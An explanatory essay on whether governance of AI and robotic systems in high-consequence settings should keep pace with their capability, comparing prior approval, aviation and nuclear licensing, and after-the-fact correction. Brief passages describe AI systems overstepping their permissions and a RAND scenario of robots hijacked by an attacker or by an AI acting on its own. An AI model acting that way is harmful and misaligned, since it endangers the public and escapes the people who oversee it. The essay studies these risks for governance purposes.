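# Whether governance should keep pace with the capability of AI and robotic systems where errors are costly

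## What it means for governance to keep pace with capability

Computers have controlled dangerous machinery for decades, mostly in fixed routines, behind fences or with a trained operator at the controls. Newer systems operate with fewer constraints. Some drive cars on public roads, some assist surgeons, some work beside people in factories, and some are only software, running unattended for hours with access to other people's files. Governance of these systems consists of the standards they must meet, the people accountable for them, and the bodies that can monitor and stop them. States, professions, insurers and the firms themselves each run part of it.

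People often complain that governance falls behind the machines. *The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag* (Liu, 2026) treats this as the central risk of embodied AI, which is AI that senses and acts through a physical machine such as a robot, vehicle or drone. Liu argues that institutions determine whether anyone notices a harm and limits it before it becomes entrenched, but does not claim that slow institutions do more damage than the machines. Liu mainly has jobs and wages in mind, where a late response is often still useful, and the complaint is stronger where one mistake can kill somebody.

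### High-consequence settings

A high-consequence setting is a place or task in which a single error can cause death, large loss or irreversible harm. How strongly a setting fits this description depends on how severe the harm is, how far it can be undone, and how little time there is to intervene between the error and the harm. The harm must be severe for a setting to qualify at all. The other two features determine how much good a correction can do, so a large payment that a bank holds for a day before release barely qualifies.

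A surgical robot is a clear example of a system where errors are costly. If an instrument cuts an artery, the patient may die; if it severs a nerve, the nerve may never recover. The surgeon has only seconds to respond.

A warehouse robot is harder to classify by model alone, because the harm it can do depends on its setting. Behind a fence, a robot that misjudges a shelf breaks some stock. If people walk the same floor, that robot, carrying a full load, can crush someone before anyone reaches a stop button. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), which proposes a framework for grading how far people can trust robots, similarly criticizes labels like "indoor operation" for leaving out payload, workspace, human proximity and other variables that directly affect the risk.

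A software agent is a program built on an AI model that carries out tasks by operating other software. An agent with access to a hospital network moves nothing physical, but its errors can still harm patients. If it can only read the appointment calendar, its worst error is probably a missed appointment, but if it can write to the medication orders, a nurse who trusts the screen can give a patient the wrong dose. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) attributes this difference to the scope of an agent's permissions, which determines how much damage its abilities can do.

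The hospital agent also shows a weakness in the definition. Hours may pass between a wrong entry and the injection, but nobody can intervene while the error goes unnoticed. The time available to intervene must therefore be measured from when someone could reasonably notice the error. Reversibility needs the same care, because restoring a deleted record from a backup doesn't undo harm to a patient whom doctors treated without it.

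Errors can be costly in a setting even if severe failures are rare there. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article on how societies manage dangerous technology, describes civilian nuclear power as a low-probability, high-consequence technology and treats civil aviation as a related case. Rarity slows learning. Most people who work with such systems, and even most institutions, will never see a severe failure, so they learn little from their own experience about the risk that matters most.

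### Capability and permission

Capability is what a system can do, whether or not anyone has allowed it. Permission is what a particular system is allowed to do, which depends on where it operates, whom it serves and how it is supervised.

The same wheeled robot, with the same motors, cameras and software, could carry trays of parts to a packing bench in a warehouse or trays of food to residents in a dementia ward. A dropped tray of parts delays packing by a few minutes, while a tray that reaches a resident who cannot swallow solid food could choke her. Residents may also step into the robot's path, take a neighbour's plate or ask the robot for things. *ARC* (Eide and Holt, 2026), a proposal for governing deployed robots, gives the example of a care home resident who tells a robot to hand over her insulin. The robot may be able to fetch it, but according to the proposal it should refuse without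 distressing her, alert the nursing staff and record the exchange.

Eide and Holt would therefore permit one robot to do one class of task at one site, so permission to work in a warehouse would not extend to a hospital ward. Their paper is a preprint from Wybe Labs, the company behind two of the three schemes it combines, and its worked example uses illustrative scores. The paper is useful for drawing the distinction, but it is not evidence that the schemes work.

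Eide and Holt's argument also overreaches a little. They call capability "invariant" from site to site, but *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* points out that validating a robot with one gripper, payload or workspace does not show that it still works when those change. The tray robot may be worse at its job among walking frames and wet floors, so a ward manager needs to know whether it can do the task there as well as whether it is allowed to. Eide and Holt's claim that no existing framework has put the distinction into operation also looks too strong. *EmbodiedGovBench* (2026), a set of proposed tests for robots published some months earlier, already includes a measure of how often a system uses abilities it has no permission to use, for instance by opening a restricted door. The benchmark counts this as a governance failure even if the robot gets through the door without difficulty.

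*Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) formalizes the same separation for software. It defines $K_g$ as the set of actions that agent $g$ can produce, given its model, tools, credentials and environment, and $A_{d,u,g}$ as the ceiling of authority that its principal $u$ (the party it acts for) has declared. Nothing in $K_g$ raises the ceiling, so an agent that has a tool does not thereby have permission to use it. The agent's assigned role, $R_g$, does not raise the ceiling either. In practice, people often try to restrict an agent by describing its job. An instruction such as "you are a scheduling assistant" may steer what the agent does, but by itself it creates no enforceable boundary. If the hospital wants to keep the agent out of the medication orders, it has to enforce that limit in the system that grants access.

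### Standards, accountability and oversight

Governance has three components:

- A **standard** is a written, agreed requirement against which someone can check a system or an organisation.
- **Accountability** means that an identified person or body must explain what happened, bear the consequences and put it right.
- **Oversight** is the power and the ability to watch a system or its maker, and to correct or stop it. Human supervision is the narrower case in which a person can approve, interrupt or override the actions of a running system.

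The ward robot shows why two of these do not make up for a missing third. Suppose the home has a manager who answers for the robot and a night nurse with a stop button, but no written requirement for what the robot should do when a resident grabs the tray. The nurse has no agreed point at which to press the button. After an injury, neither the manager nor the family can point to a requirement that the robot met or breached. Standards that cover only some of the robot's behaviour leave a similar gap. Eide and Holt observe that the main international robot safety standards cover physical matters such as collision forces and emergency stops, but not whether a robot can recognise the limits of its authority, so a robot could pass every force test and still hand over the insulin.

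Suppose the standard and the nurse are still in place, but nobody is accountable. A resident is scalded and the nurse stops the robot. The manufacturer blames the firm that installed it, the installer blames a software update, and the home says it followed the manual. Nobody explains anything to the family, and nobody has much reason to pay for a repair. Liu argues that this is likely in embodied AI because the company that supplies the model or platform may control what the machine can do, while the consequences fall at a site that someone else runs. Liu proposes giving each firm duties in proportion to the decisions it controls, and keeping records that connect a model version to what happened on site.

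Without oversight, the home still has a good standard and a named firm that must answer for failures, but nobody on the night shift can see the robot or halt it, so staff find out about a failure in the morning. The problem gets worse if the robot changes. Eide and Holt note that a robot which learns on site may be a different system a month after its initial assessment, so its certificate may no longer describe it accurately.

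### Speed, coverage and competence

People who say that governance should keep pace can mean its speed (how soon institutions respond), its coverage (how many systems and risks they reach), or its competence (whether they can check a system and stop it).

Liu defines governance lag as the delay, and the shortfall in competence, between a change in what systems do and an institutional response able to deal with it. Liu proposes that only four things end the delay: a changed enforceable obligation, a formal regulatory or competition review, a funded programme, or material help that has arrived. Public statements and preliminary consultations do not count. Liu also warns against relying on the delay alone, since institutions may react quickly to the deployments they can see when only a small share of deployments is reported.

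Competence is the easiest of the three to overlook, because an incompetent response can look like an adequate one. Writing about law in general, Andrew Askland argued in his introduction to *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight* (Marchant, Allenby and Herkert, 2011) that judges, legislators and regulators all apply principles to facts, and cannot choose or apply the right principle if they misunderstand the facts. For example, an agency could keep a complete register of care home robots and update it daily, but have nobody on staff who can read a robot's logs. It would do well on speed and coverage but be unable to tell a safe robot from a dangerous one.

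"Match" and "exceed" also need a separate meaning for each, because capability and governance have no common unit.

| | Governance matches capability when | Governance exceeds capability when |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | an enforceable response arrives before a new use has spread far enough to do serious harm | the response is in force before the new use begins |
| Coverage | every system in a high-consequence setting, with each serious risk it carries, falls under some institution's check | checks also reach systems still in testing and abilities that nobody yet uses |
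| Competence | overseers can test the maker's claims, notice a failure and stop the system in time | overseers can still do so when the maker did not foresee the failure, or when one safeguard has already broken |

Governance that exceeds capability is not automatically better, because a rule in force before a use begins was written by someone who had not seen that use. But the case for a margin of competence is strong in high-consequence settings, since the failures that kill people are often ones the maker did not foresee.

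An overseer does not need to be better than the machine at its task. A lift inspector needs to know how cables and brakes fail and to have the authority to close the lift. The ward nurse does not need to plan routes as well as the tray robot does, as long as she can see when it is taking a meal to the wrong bed and has a working stop button.

There is some historical support for this. *Social Control of Technological Risks* counts civil aviation and (more controversially) nuclear power as successes of risk management, even though nobody could calculate every way such complicated systems might fail. Engineers built in several layers of protection so that one failure would not grow into a catastrophe, and technically competent organisations ran a fairly small number of facilities or highly standardised designs. It is uncertain how far this experience applies to AI. The same article lists "diffuse,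 expansive, and weakly defined technological capabilities" among the hardest risks to manage, and that description seems to fit a general-purpose AI model much better than a reactor.

The argument also depends on failures being easier to recognise than to avoid. That holds for trays, but it may not hold for a surgical plan that departs from what any human surgeon would do, because the overseer cannot tell whether the plan is excellent or fatal until the operation is over. She then has to rely on indirect checks, such as records of past outcomes, a second system, or a limit on what the machine may attempt.

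### The pacing problem and the Collingridge dilemma

One explanation for why institutions might fail to keep up is the pacing problem, the growing gap between how fast technology changes and how fast law adapts. Gary Marchant, a law professor at Arizona State University, described it in *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and the Law* (2011). He distinguishes problems governed by obsolete rules, roughly a failure of speed, from problems with no meaningful oversight, roughly a failure of coverage.

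Marchant gives two reasons why law falls behind technology. The first is that legislators write rules as though circumstances won't change. In 1990 the US Congress tied a graduated set of air pollution duties to the ozone limit then in force, although the same statute required regulators to review that limit every five years. When they changed it in 1997, the duties no longer made sense, and years of litigation and revisions to the rules followed. The second is that institutions have slowed down. American agencies, for instance, must produce more and more analysis for a new rule to survive in court.

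Marchant's evidence doesn't fully support his thesis. Much of it consists of specialists in many fields saying that the law lags behind their field, and he describes his legal cases as anecdotal. This shows that the complaint is widespread, but not how large the gap is or whether it is growing everywhere. Marchant also concedes that delay can be useful, because early rules can lock in an inferior technology and stable law lets people plan. He quotes Warren Burger, later Chief Justice of the United States, who wrote in 1967 that it was not the law's role "to keep fully in pace with science".

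A deeper difficulty is the Collingridge dilemma, which David Collingridge set out in 1980 in *The Social Control of Technology*. He argued that to avoid a technology's harms, people must both know that it will do harm and be able to change it, and that they seldom have both at once. Genus and Stirling's *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* quotes him as saying that early in a technology's life "not enough can be known about its harmful social consequences", and that by the time the consequences are plain, "control has become costly and slow". His example was the car, as Croy (1996) recounts in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*. In 1908 people could still have changed how cars were designed and used, but they could not foresee the air pollution or the trouble with leaded petrol. By the time the damage was clear, decades later, too much else depended on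 cars to change them easily.

The pacing problem and the dilemma call for different remedies. Faster legislatures would reduce the pacing problem, but they would not resolve the dilemma, because a parliament that could pass a law overnight in 1908 would still not have known what to put in it.

Collingridge thought prediction was hopeless and relied instead on what he called corrigibility. A decision is corrigible when people can discover a mistake quickly and cheaply, and when the mistake does only small damage that they can soon remove. High-consequence settings are defined by nearly the opposite conditions. People cannot make an error such as a severed artery corrigible, but they can still reverse the decision to deploy a system. A care home can try a robot in one ward, on one shift, with a nurse beside it, and withdraw it after a week. Collingridge's remedy applies to high-consequence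 settings mostly in this form, and the first error during the trial can still kill someone.

Croy raises a further objection. Flexibility costs money, and its price is hardest to estimate early in a technology's life, when flexibility is supposed to help most. If nobody can predict the mistakes, nobody can say how much it is worth spending to be able to correct them. Croy answers that knowledge is a matter of degree. For example, forecasters in 1990 could say far more about the electric car than anyone in 1908 could say about the car.

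*Social Control of Technological Risks* reaches a similar conclusion from the record of environmental and safety regulation since the 1970s. New technologies often cause harm in familiar ways, so regulators who already understand how a pollutant spreads can anticipate much of the harm from a new source of it. In the case of the ward robot, engineers understand crushing, scalding and falls well enough to write rules about them now. But they understand much less about how an AI model will interpret a confused person's request, and the dilemma applies there almost in full.

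### Four views and the questions that divide them

The first of the four main views is that institutions must be ready before anyone uses a system. In practice, this means an authority or accredited body must first accept evidence that the system is safe. Opponents of prior approval prefer to deal with harms through recalls, fines, lawsuits and insurance once a system is in use. A middle position favours staged permission, which starts narrow, widens as evidence accumulates and can shrink again. The most restrictive view is that developers and governments should withhold some capabilities altogether, for example in weapons or frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time).

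Their supporters differ partly in values, such as how much benefit they would give up to prevent a death. But a good part of the quarrel is about facts, and six questions matter most:

- Can anyone show that a system is safe before people use it? Prior approval depends on this. The usual vehicle is a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment.
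- Does human supervision still work as machines improve, or do people stop paying attention to a system that is nearly always right?
- Can overseers stay competent when the expertise sits in the firms they oversee, and can they stay independent of those firms?
- How far do rules lag behind machines, and could anyone write them faster without making them worse?
- Do operators report failures, and do makers then correct them? If they do not, staged permission has little evidence to work with and after-the-fact correction has little to correct.
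- Who answers when a machine causes harm? Lawsuits and insurance discourage carelessness only if a court or an insurer can find the party that was careless and make it pay.

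## The view that institutions must be ready before a system is used

Governments already require evidence that an aircraft or nuclear power station is safe before it is used. Some policy researchers now want them to extend this rule, known as prior approval, to robots.

### The argument and its premises

The argument starts from irreversible harms. The threat of fines, recalls and lawsuits may make firms careful, but these penalties take effect only after an injury and cannot help a patient who has already died. If the first failure may be fatal, it is much better to find it in a test. Eide and Holt cite ASIMOV-2.0, a set of Google DeepMind tests in which AI models had to respect the limits of a particular robot body, such as how much force it may use. In the hardest condition, every leading model of 2025 broke at least 30% of the constraints. Newer models may do better, but the tests exposed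 the weakness without injuring anybody. Opponents of prior approval base much of their case on the patients who die waiting for a better machine.

The maker also usually gains most from selling the system and knows more about it than anyone else. The maker has the design files and test logs, which a regulator could reconstruct only slowly and at great expense. Putting the burden of proof on the maker therefore seems both cheaper and fairer.

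The burden of proof matters most when the evidence is inconclusive. Suppose tests leave it unclear whether a surgical robot confuses two kinds of tissue. If the regulator has to prove danger, surgeons keep using the robot, and the maker has little reason to settle the question. If the maker has to prove safety, the robot stays out of use until it does, which gives the maker a strong reason to pay for a study. But a firm that profits from approval also has a reason to present its evidence favorably, so the regulator must be able to recognize a weak submission. The crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX cast doubt on whether regulators can do this.

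The remaining premise is that more capable systems can do more harm before anyone intervenes. Eide and Holt point out that a remote-controlled robot causes harm only through its operator's actions, while a robot that works alone for long periods can make its own errors with nobody watching. They conclude that regulators should demand steadily more evidence as autonomy increases.

The evidence required for approval should rise with the harm a system could do in the job for which its maker seeks approval. Greater capability does not by itself justify requiring more evidence, because a more capable system may make fewer errors and so do less harm in total, even if each error has wider effects. The reason to require more is the damage one error can do before somebody stops it, and that depends on what the system is allowed to do as well as what it can do. A very able robot behind a fence needs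 less evidence than a clumsy one that lifts patients. Capability still matters, because people give more capable systems more dangerous jobs.

### How aviation approves a design

Aviation regulators have worked roughly this way for decades. Their main instrument is the type certificate, which covers a design rather than a single aircraft. In the United States the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) issues it, in a process that the FAA's *Original Design Approval Process* divides into five phases. In outline, the work goes like this:

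1. The maker describes the aircraft and applies for a certificate.
2. The FAA fixes the "certification basis", the set of rules that this design must meet. The maker proposes how to deal with any feature the rules did not foresee.
3. The two sides agree on a plan that pairs each rule with a test, analysis or inspection.
4. The maker carries out the plan, and the FAA checks the results and decides whether the design complies.
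5. The FAA issues the certificate, and the maker keeps watch on the aircraft in service and corrects faults.

The maker carries the burden of proof throughout. Under the federal statute, which OpenJurist reproduces, an applicant that submits design data must certify that the data show compliance. If the design departs from a standard, the applicant must certify that something else provides equivalent safety, and the FAA must agree.

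How much an applicant must prove about a system depends on what happens when it fails. Engineers list the "failure conditions" of each system and sort them by severity. European regulators use the following version of the severity scale.

| Severity | Typical effect | Highest average probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | slightly smaller safety margin, some extra work for the crew | 1 in 1,000 (a guide only) |
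| Major | clearly smaller margin, possible injuries | 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | much smaller margin, serious or fatal injury to a few people | 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | many deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | 1 in 1 billion |

The last figure is often quoted as if it applied to a whole aircraft, but it applies to one failure condition. The International Federation of Airworthiness explains the arithmetic. Regulators wanted aircraft systems to cause less than one accident in 10 million flight hours, or $10^{-7}$ per hour. They assumed that a large aircraft has about 100 failure conditions that could kill, so each may contribute at most

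$$\frac{10^{-7}}{100} = 10^{-9} \text{ per flight hour.}$$

If 1,000 aircraft of one type each fly 3,000 hours a year for 30 years, they fly 90 million hours in total. Over that time, a failure condition exactly at the limit would occur 0.09 times on average. This fits the verbal definition of "extremely improbable" given by the aviation training firm Sassofia (2024), a failure that nobody expects in the whole working life of all aircraft of the type. But if all 100 conditions were exactly at the limit, the fleet would have about nine catastrophes on average.

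Designers must assume that any single component can fail during a flight, however unlikely that failure is on Sassofia's scale. The FAA's *AC 25.1309-1A* (1988) required the aircraft to remain able to fly and land safely after such a failure. Its replacement, *AC 25.1309-1B*, counts several failures as one if the applicant cannot show that they are independent, so two computers that run the same faulty program offer less protection than they seem to.

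The FAA also accepts that some probabilities can't be calculated. Emergency evacuations have too many possible causes for anyone to estimate how often escape equipment will fail when people need it, so the FAA requires particular design features or specific reliability demonstrations instead. It also distinguishes a "failure", in which a part stops working as intended, from an "error", which may be a mistake in the requirements or the design. Makers look for errors through a disciplined development process known as development assurance.

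This distinction makes the billion-hour target hard to apply to AI. A learned model that mistakes a resident's arm for a bed rail has not broken down the way a pump does. It is unclear whether testing could confirm such a low rate. The target also came from decades of accident records, and nobody has comparable records for care robots.

To get an operating certificate, an airline must show that it can train its crews and maintain its aircraft. Some maintenance tasks are conditions of the aircraft's design approval, often because a hidden fault would otherwise remain until a second fault made it deadly.

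### How a nuclear plant gets its licence

Nuclear regulators license a particular plant at a particular site, and the traditional American procedure requires a company to show twice that the plant is safe. The company first applies to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission for a construction permit and submits a preliminary safety analysis of the site and the design. The analysis includes a set of accidents, such as a burst coolant pipe, that the plant must withstand without a dangerous release of radiation. The Commission's staff question the analysis, an independent committee of experts reviews it, and the Commission holds a hearing before it decides.

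Once the company has its permit, it builds the reactor under inspection. It then applies for an operating licence with a final safety analysis, emergency plans and binding limits on how it will run the reactor. A newer route combines the permit and the licence, and lets a company reuse a design that the Commission has already certified. The company must still show by inspection and test that the finished plant matches the approved design. The details are changing because the president ordered the Commission in May 2025 to rewrite its rules and decide faster.

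The operating company's duties continue after approval. The people at the reactor controls must pass examinations for individual licences, and the company must report serious events and seek permission for changes that go beyond its safety analysis. Inspectors work permanently at the plant.

| | Airliner | Nuclear plant |
|---|---|---|
| The applicant must show | that the design meets every applicable rule or offers equivalent safety | that this design, on this site, can withstand a defined set of accidents |
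| The regulator must show | which rules apply, and grounds for finding that the design complies | grounds for finding that the plant will adequately protect the public |
| The operator must show | trained crews and maintenance that keeps to the approved conditions | licensed staff, emergency plans and operation within the set limits |

Robots seem to need both certification of their design and approval for each place they are used. A type certificate could establish whether the brakes work on a hospital robot that carries trays, since the brakes are the same everywhere, but someone would still have to decide, ward by ward, where the robot may go. An authority that made these decisions for every robot would soon run out of inspectors.

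### Ashby's law of requisite variety

There is also a theoretical argument that governance should match or exceed what it governs, from cybernetics, the study of control in machines and living things. In *An Introduction to Cybernetics*, Ashby (1956) proved what he called the law of requisite variety.

Ashby pictured regulation as a table. Each row is a disturbance, each column is a response open to the regulator, and each cell is the resulting outcome. The regulator sees which disturbance has occurred and picks a response. Ashby assumed that the same response never produces the same outcome for two different disturbances.

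With $D$ disturbances and $R$ responses, any given outcome can then appear at most $R$ times in the whole table, once per column. The regulator has to pick one cell in each of the $D$ rows. The number of different outcomes, $N$, therefore satisfies

$$N \geq \frac{D}{R}.$$

If a delivery robot has 12 possible faults and its overseer has 3 responses, the overseer cannot reduce the outcomes to fewer than $12/3 = 4$ kinds. If only one outcome is acceptable, at most 3 of the 12 faults can end in it. To bring every fault to that outcome, the overseer would need 12 responses, one for each fault, and they would have to be the right ones.

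The overseer must also be able to tell the faults apart. Ashby held that a regulator's capacity to regulate cannot exceed its capacity as a channel of communication. A night nurse with twelve written procedures but a single red warning light cannot tell from the light which procedure is needed, and so in practice has only one response.

The assumption about columns often fails, which makes oversight easier. Cutting the power may bring a slow wheeled robot to the same harmless halt whether the fault lies in its camera, its map or its motor. Ashby allowed for such repeats. If each outcome can appear $k$ times in a column, the minimum falls to $D/(kR)$. With $k = 4$, the delivery robot's overseer faces a minimum of $12/(4 \times 3) = 1$, so three responses may be enough. Principia Cybernetica's *The Law of Requisite Variety* gives a natural example of simple regulation, a bacterium that copes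 with a complicated environment by moving at random more or less. Surgical robots and aircraft are harder to oversee, partly because stopping halfway is not safe for them.

An institution can also lower $D$. Ashby observed that when a regulator with fixed capacity faces too many disturbances, it can succeed only if they turn out to vary less than they appear to. He was writing about finding such constraints, but an institution can impose them. Suppose that 9 of the robot's 12 faults can occur only in lifts, on stairs or in residents' rooms. If the care home keeps the robot in a ground-floor service corridor, 3 faults remain, and the same 3 responses can in principle bring them all to one outcome. This requires no change in the robot's capability or the overseer's knowledge.

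So the law supports the claim that overseers need enough responses for the ways a machine can go wrong where it is allowed to work, which is narrower than "match or exceed" suggests. Restricting where a robot works also limits what it can do, since a robot confined to the corridor cannot take breakfast to someone in bed. The law is also a theorem about tables, as Ashby stressed, so it does not help count the faults of a real machine, and nobody knows what $D$ is for a general-purpose AI model that takes spoken requests.

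### Who wants institutions in place first

The most alarming recent case for preparing institutions early comes from RAND, an American policy research organisation. In *Averting a Robot Catastrophe*, Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues (2025) consider what could happen if artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any intellectual task a human can, ran on mobile robots with dexterous hands. Their main worry is that an attacker, or an AI acting on its own, might exploit a flaw common to many robots and hijack them all at once. In one scenario, hijacked vehicles and drones carry explosives to the oil and gas tanks around the ports of Los Angeles and Long Beach while other vehicles block the emergency services.

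Vermeer and colleagues begin with safe design and security, backed by liability, standards and some bans. For example, governments might keep AGI out of the controllers of mobile robots, or let robots receive software updates only at authorised wired charging stations. They also propose that designers give a robot only the capabilities its job requires, and that regulators ask for a justification of each addition. This lowers $D$ at the design stage, because a hijacked floor cleaner without arms can do far less harm than a hijacked humanoid.

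None of this amounts to a full licensing scheme. Vermeer and colleagues suggest that makers, especially foreign ones, might have to meet standards before they sell robots in the United States, and they admit that most, if not all, restrictions would have an economic cost. They argue most firmly that institutions should take shape now, while designs are cheap to change.

Their evidence for the danger consists of scenarios, and they acknowledge that experts disagree about when AGI might arrive. Their precedents are the FAA and the Transportation Security Administration, which they say made flying safer. But Congress created the FAA in 1958 after a series of mid-air collisions, and the TSA after the attacks of September 2001. Those cases suggest that dedicated institutions can work, but give little reason to expect that a country will build one before a disaster.

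Perlo, Robey and colleagues (2025), in *Embodied AI*, come closer to prior approval in the strict sense. They want national bodies to require that embodied AI systems pass safety evaluations and be certified before public use. Each system would carry a document stating how its maker trained it, where it is meant to operate and how it scored on safety tests. The law could then restrict the system to the places listed in the document. A self-driving limousine would face stricter tests than a toy. They also mention a stricter option, which is to allow only systems with quantitative proof of safety.

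The EU's Machinery Regulation of 2023 already requires makers to test machines against safety rules before sale, so the proposal extends an existing practice. But Perlo and colleagues acknowledge that few reliable benchmarks cover embodied AI, and that it is unrealistic to expect laboratories that now check materials and locking mechanisms to judge an autonomous robot. If a government imposed the requirement now, its certifiers would have to refuse almost everything or approve robots on weak evidence. Approval on weak evidence might be worse, because a hospital that trusts the certificate may drop precautions it would otherwise have taken.

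### Frozen designs and protected incumbents

Critics object that approval locks in old designs, because regulators judge new machines by rules written for earlier ones. Aviation regulation partly addresses this. According to the FAA's *How it Works*, an applicant with an unusual design can propose alternative safety measures, and the FAA can issue special conditions, exemptions or findings of equivalent safety. Rules that require a result are also easier to apply to new machines than rules that prescribe a particular part. For example, the International Federation of Airworthiness reports that European regulators plan to apply the one-in-a-billion limit to electric air taxis that carry passengers over crowded areas.

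The objection is still partly right, because every special condition takes negotiation, which a familiar design avoids. Under an older text of the federal rules, in Chan Robles' *14 C.F.R. Subpart B*, an applicant must generally meet the requirements in force on the date of application, and the FAA approves major changes to a certified design separately. A maker may therefore find it cheaper to modify an old design than to start a new one.

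Robots make this harder because their software changes often. If every update needs fresh approval, a maker may leave a known fault in place for months. If only major updates need it, someone has to decide which updates are major, which is hard because a small change in training can alter a learned model's behaviour in ways its maker did not intend.

The other objection is that approval protects large, established firms, because much of its cost is fixed. If approval cost $5 million, a firm that sold 10,000 robots would pay $500 per robot, while a newcomer that sold 100 would pay $50,000. Lighter requirements for low-risk machines would help, and so would a publicly funded national test laboratory, one of the options Perlo and colleagues raise for checking safety.

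A market without approval may favour incumbents too. A hospital that cannot check a robot's safety itself will probably buy from a name it knows, and a certificate that buyers trust would help an unknown firm compete. Which effect is larger probably depends on how much approval costs and who writes the tests. Perlo and colleagues also want industry to lead in setting standards, because it has the expertise and can move faster than international bodies. That could help incumbents further, since the firms with engineers to spare for committees would draft the tests their smaller rivals have to pass.

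## The view that harms are better corrected after systems are in use

Supporters of correcting harms after systems are in use want governments to control AI and robots much as the United States controls cars. Carmakers there can sell a new model without a federal regulator's approval, but they must meet federal standards and recall cars that prove defective, and people injured by a defect can sue them.

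### Permissionless innovation

Adam Thierer, a senior fellow at the R Street Institute, a free-market research organisation in Washington, calls this approach permissionless innovation. According to the institute's *The high price of regulating AI*, he holds that experiments should go ahead unless a technology poses a concrete, near-term threat, and that targeted laws should deal with specific abuses.

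Part of the argument is that regulators cannot foresee how people will use a machine. Approval tests for a hospital tray robot would probably cover collisions and spills, but they might miss patients leaning on the robot as a walking frame, a problem that a few weeks on a ward would reveal.

Supporters also argue that existing law already applies to new technology. Thierer (2025) made this case to a House subcommittee in May 2025. He said the tools already available include recall powers, product-defect law, consumer protection and common-law remedies, which injured people can seek in court without a special statute. He also cited a joint statement in which the heads of four federal agencies said that their existing powers applied to automated systems.

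Thierer does want some new legislation. In September 2025 testimony for the hearing *AI at a Crossroads*, he urged Congress to act promptly on AI policy. He wants a national framework that favours growth, and he opposes European-style regulation. He quotes the complaint that "paperwork favors the powerful", which repeats the worry that regulation protects incumbents. Long notes in *AI v. the Law* that some people even welcome the law's slowness, because an industry cannot capture a regulator that is not yet regulating it.

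Federal policy has moved towards this view. In April 2025 the Department of Transportation announced a framework for automated vehicles that put safety first among its principles, but the department also promised to remove unnecessary regulatory barriers and help companies deploy vehicles commercially. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 warned against smothering AI in bureaucracy.

Thierer's exception for concrete, near-term threats seems to cover a surgical robot that can cut an artery, so someone who accepts permissionless innovation could still want prior approval for it. The harder cases are machines whose dangers are plausible but unproven, because permissionless innovation lets their makers go ahead without prior approval.

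### How vehicle self-certification works

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) writes the federal standards for new vehicles under a 1966 law. Most of the standards set a level of performance, such as the distance in which a car must stop, and a way to test it. The maker decides what evidence it needs, certifies that its cars comply and attaches a label saying so. NHTSA does not approve cars before sale, but it buys some models afterwards and tests them.

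A car can meet every standard and still have a dangerous defect. NHTSA looks for signs of defects in owners' complaints, crash reports and data that makers must submit. If it finds a defect, it usually presses the maker to recall the cars voluntarily. It can also order a recall, which the maker can challenge in court. A maker that discovers a safety defect itself must tell NHTSA within five working days, and must also notify owners and provide a free remedy. For a software fault, the remedy may be a wireless update.

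NHTSA must find grounds to act against a car that is already on the road, so the burden of proof is nearly the reverse of the one in aviation. If the evidence is inconclusive, people keep driving the car. How well recalls work depends on whether people report faults.

The existing standards cover equipment such as brakes, lights and airbags, but not how well a self-driving car's software drives. A company could certify a self-driving car that has a conventional steering wheel and pedals without showing NHTSA that the car can recognise a pedestrian. NHTSA could still treat dangerous driving as a defect, and since 2021 it has required companies to report certain crashes. States have also added their own rules. FreightWaves' *2026 AV bill a game changer for heavy trucking* cites the lawyer Adam Raviv as saying that some require permits or testing while others forbid vehicles to operate without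 a driver.

Two bills in Congress would partly fill the gap. The BUILD America 250 Act, a transport funding bill, would give the Department of Transportation two years to write a performance standard for driverless trucks. FreightWaves' *BUILD America 250 Act hands AV trucks a fed framework* reports that manufacturers would then certify their own trucks, using a safety case to show that the automated system was at least as safe as a human-driven truck. The bill would leave liability to the courts. Mondaq's *House Passes Autonomous Vehicles Framework For Commercial Motor Vehicles* (2026) reports that the bill won a committee vote 62–2 in May, not a vote of the full House as the title suggests. The National Association of Counties (NACo, 2026) still described it as a proposal in July.

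The SELF DRIVE Act covers automated vehicles more broadly and is more contentious. FreightWaves' *Self-driving bill greenlights revenue-generating rigs* (2026) reports that the bill would stop states from prohibiting the sale of automated driving systems. It survived a committee-stage vote 12–11 in February, according to Fox News' *Congress moves to set national rules for self-driving cars, overriding states*. Versions introduced in 2017 and 2021 never became law, and neither current bill appears to have become law by early October 2026. States are still writing their own rules for driverless trucks, and *Autonomous truck deployment prompts pushback as states write rules* (Chenoweth, 2026) describes public wariness and lawsuits as companies move from testing to deployment.

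The truck bill would partly combine the two approaches. Makers would have to set out their evidence in advance, so investigators could check it after a crash, but the makers would still do the certifying themselves.

### The cost of waiting for a safer car

Delaying a machine can lead to more deaths when it would replace something more dangerous. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* quotes Mark Rosekind, then the head of NHTSA, making this point in 2016. He said that 35,200 people had died on American roads the year before, and asked how many more might die while the country waited for perfect cars.

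Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of RAND tried to answer him in *The Enemy of Good* (2017). They compared allowing automated cars once they were 10% safer than the average human driver with waiting until they were 75% or 90% safer. Their model covered 500 scenarios, which differed in when the cars arrived, how people adopted them and how the cars improved, according to RAND's *Estimating the Cost of Waiting for Nearly Perfect Automated Vehicles*.

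Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save “hundreds of thousands” of lives* reports that early introduction could prevent thousands of deaths over 15 years and possibly hundreds of thousands over 30. It saved more lives than waiting in nearly all conditions in the short term, and in every combination of conditions that Kalra and Groves explored in the long term. In some scenarios, waiting led to more than half a million additional deaths.

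These figures are not forecasts, and a simple calculation shows what drives them. Suppose 35,000 people would die each year if humans did all the driving. If automated cars drive 20% of the miles and are 10% safer, they prevent

$$35{,}000 \times 0.2 \times 0.1 = 700$$

deaths a year. If they later drive 80% of the miles and are 90% safer, they prevent 25,200. Most of the benefit comes from reaching that later stage sooner. RAND's explanation is that cars improve faster once they are on the road, and if early release brings the later stage forward by one year, it saves about 24,500 more lives.

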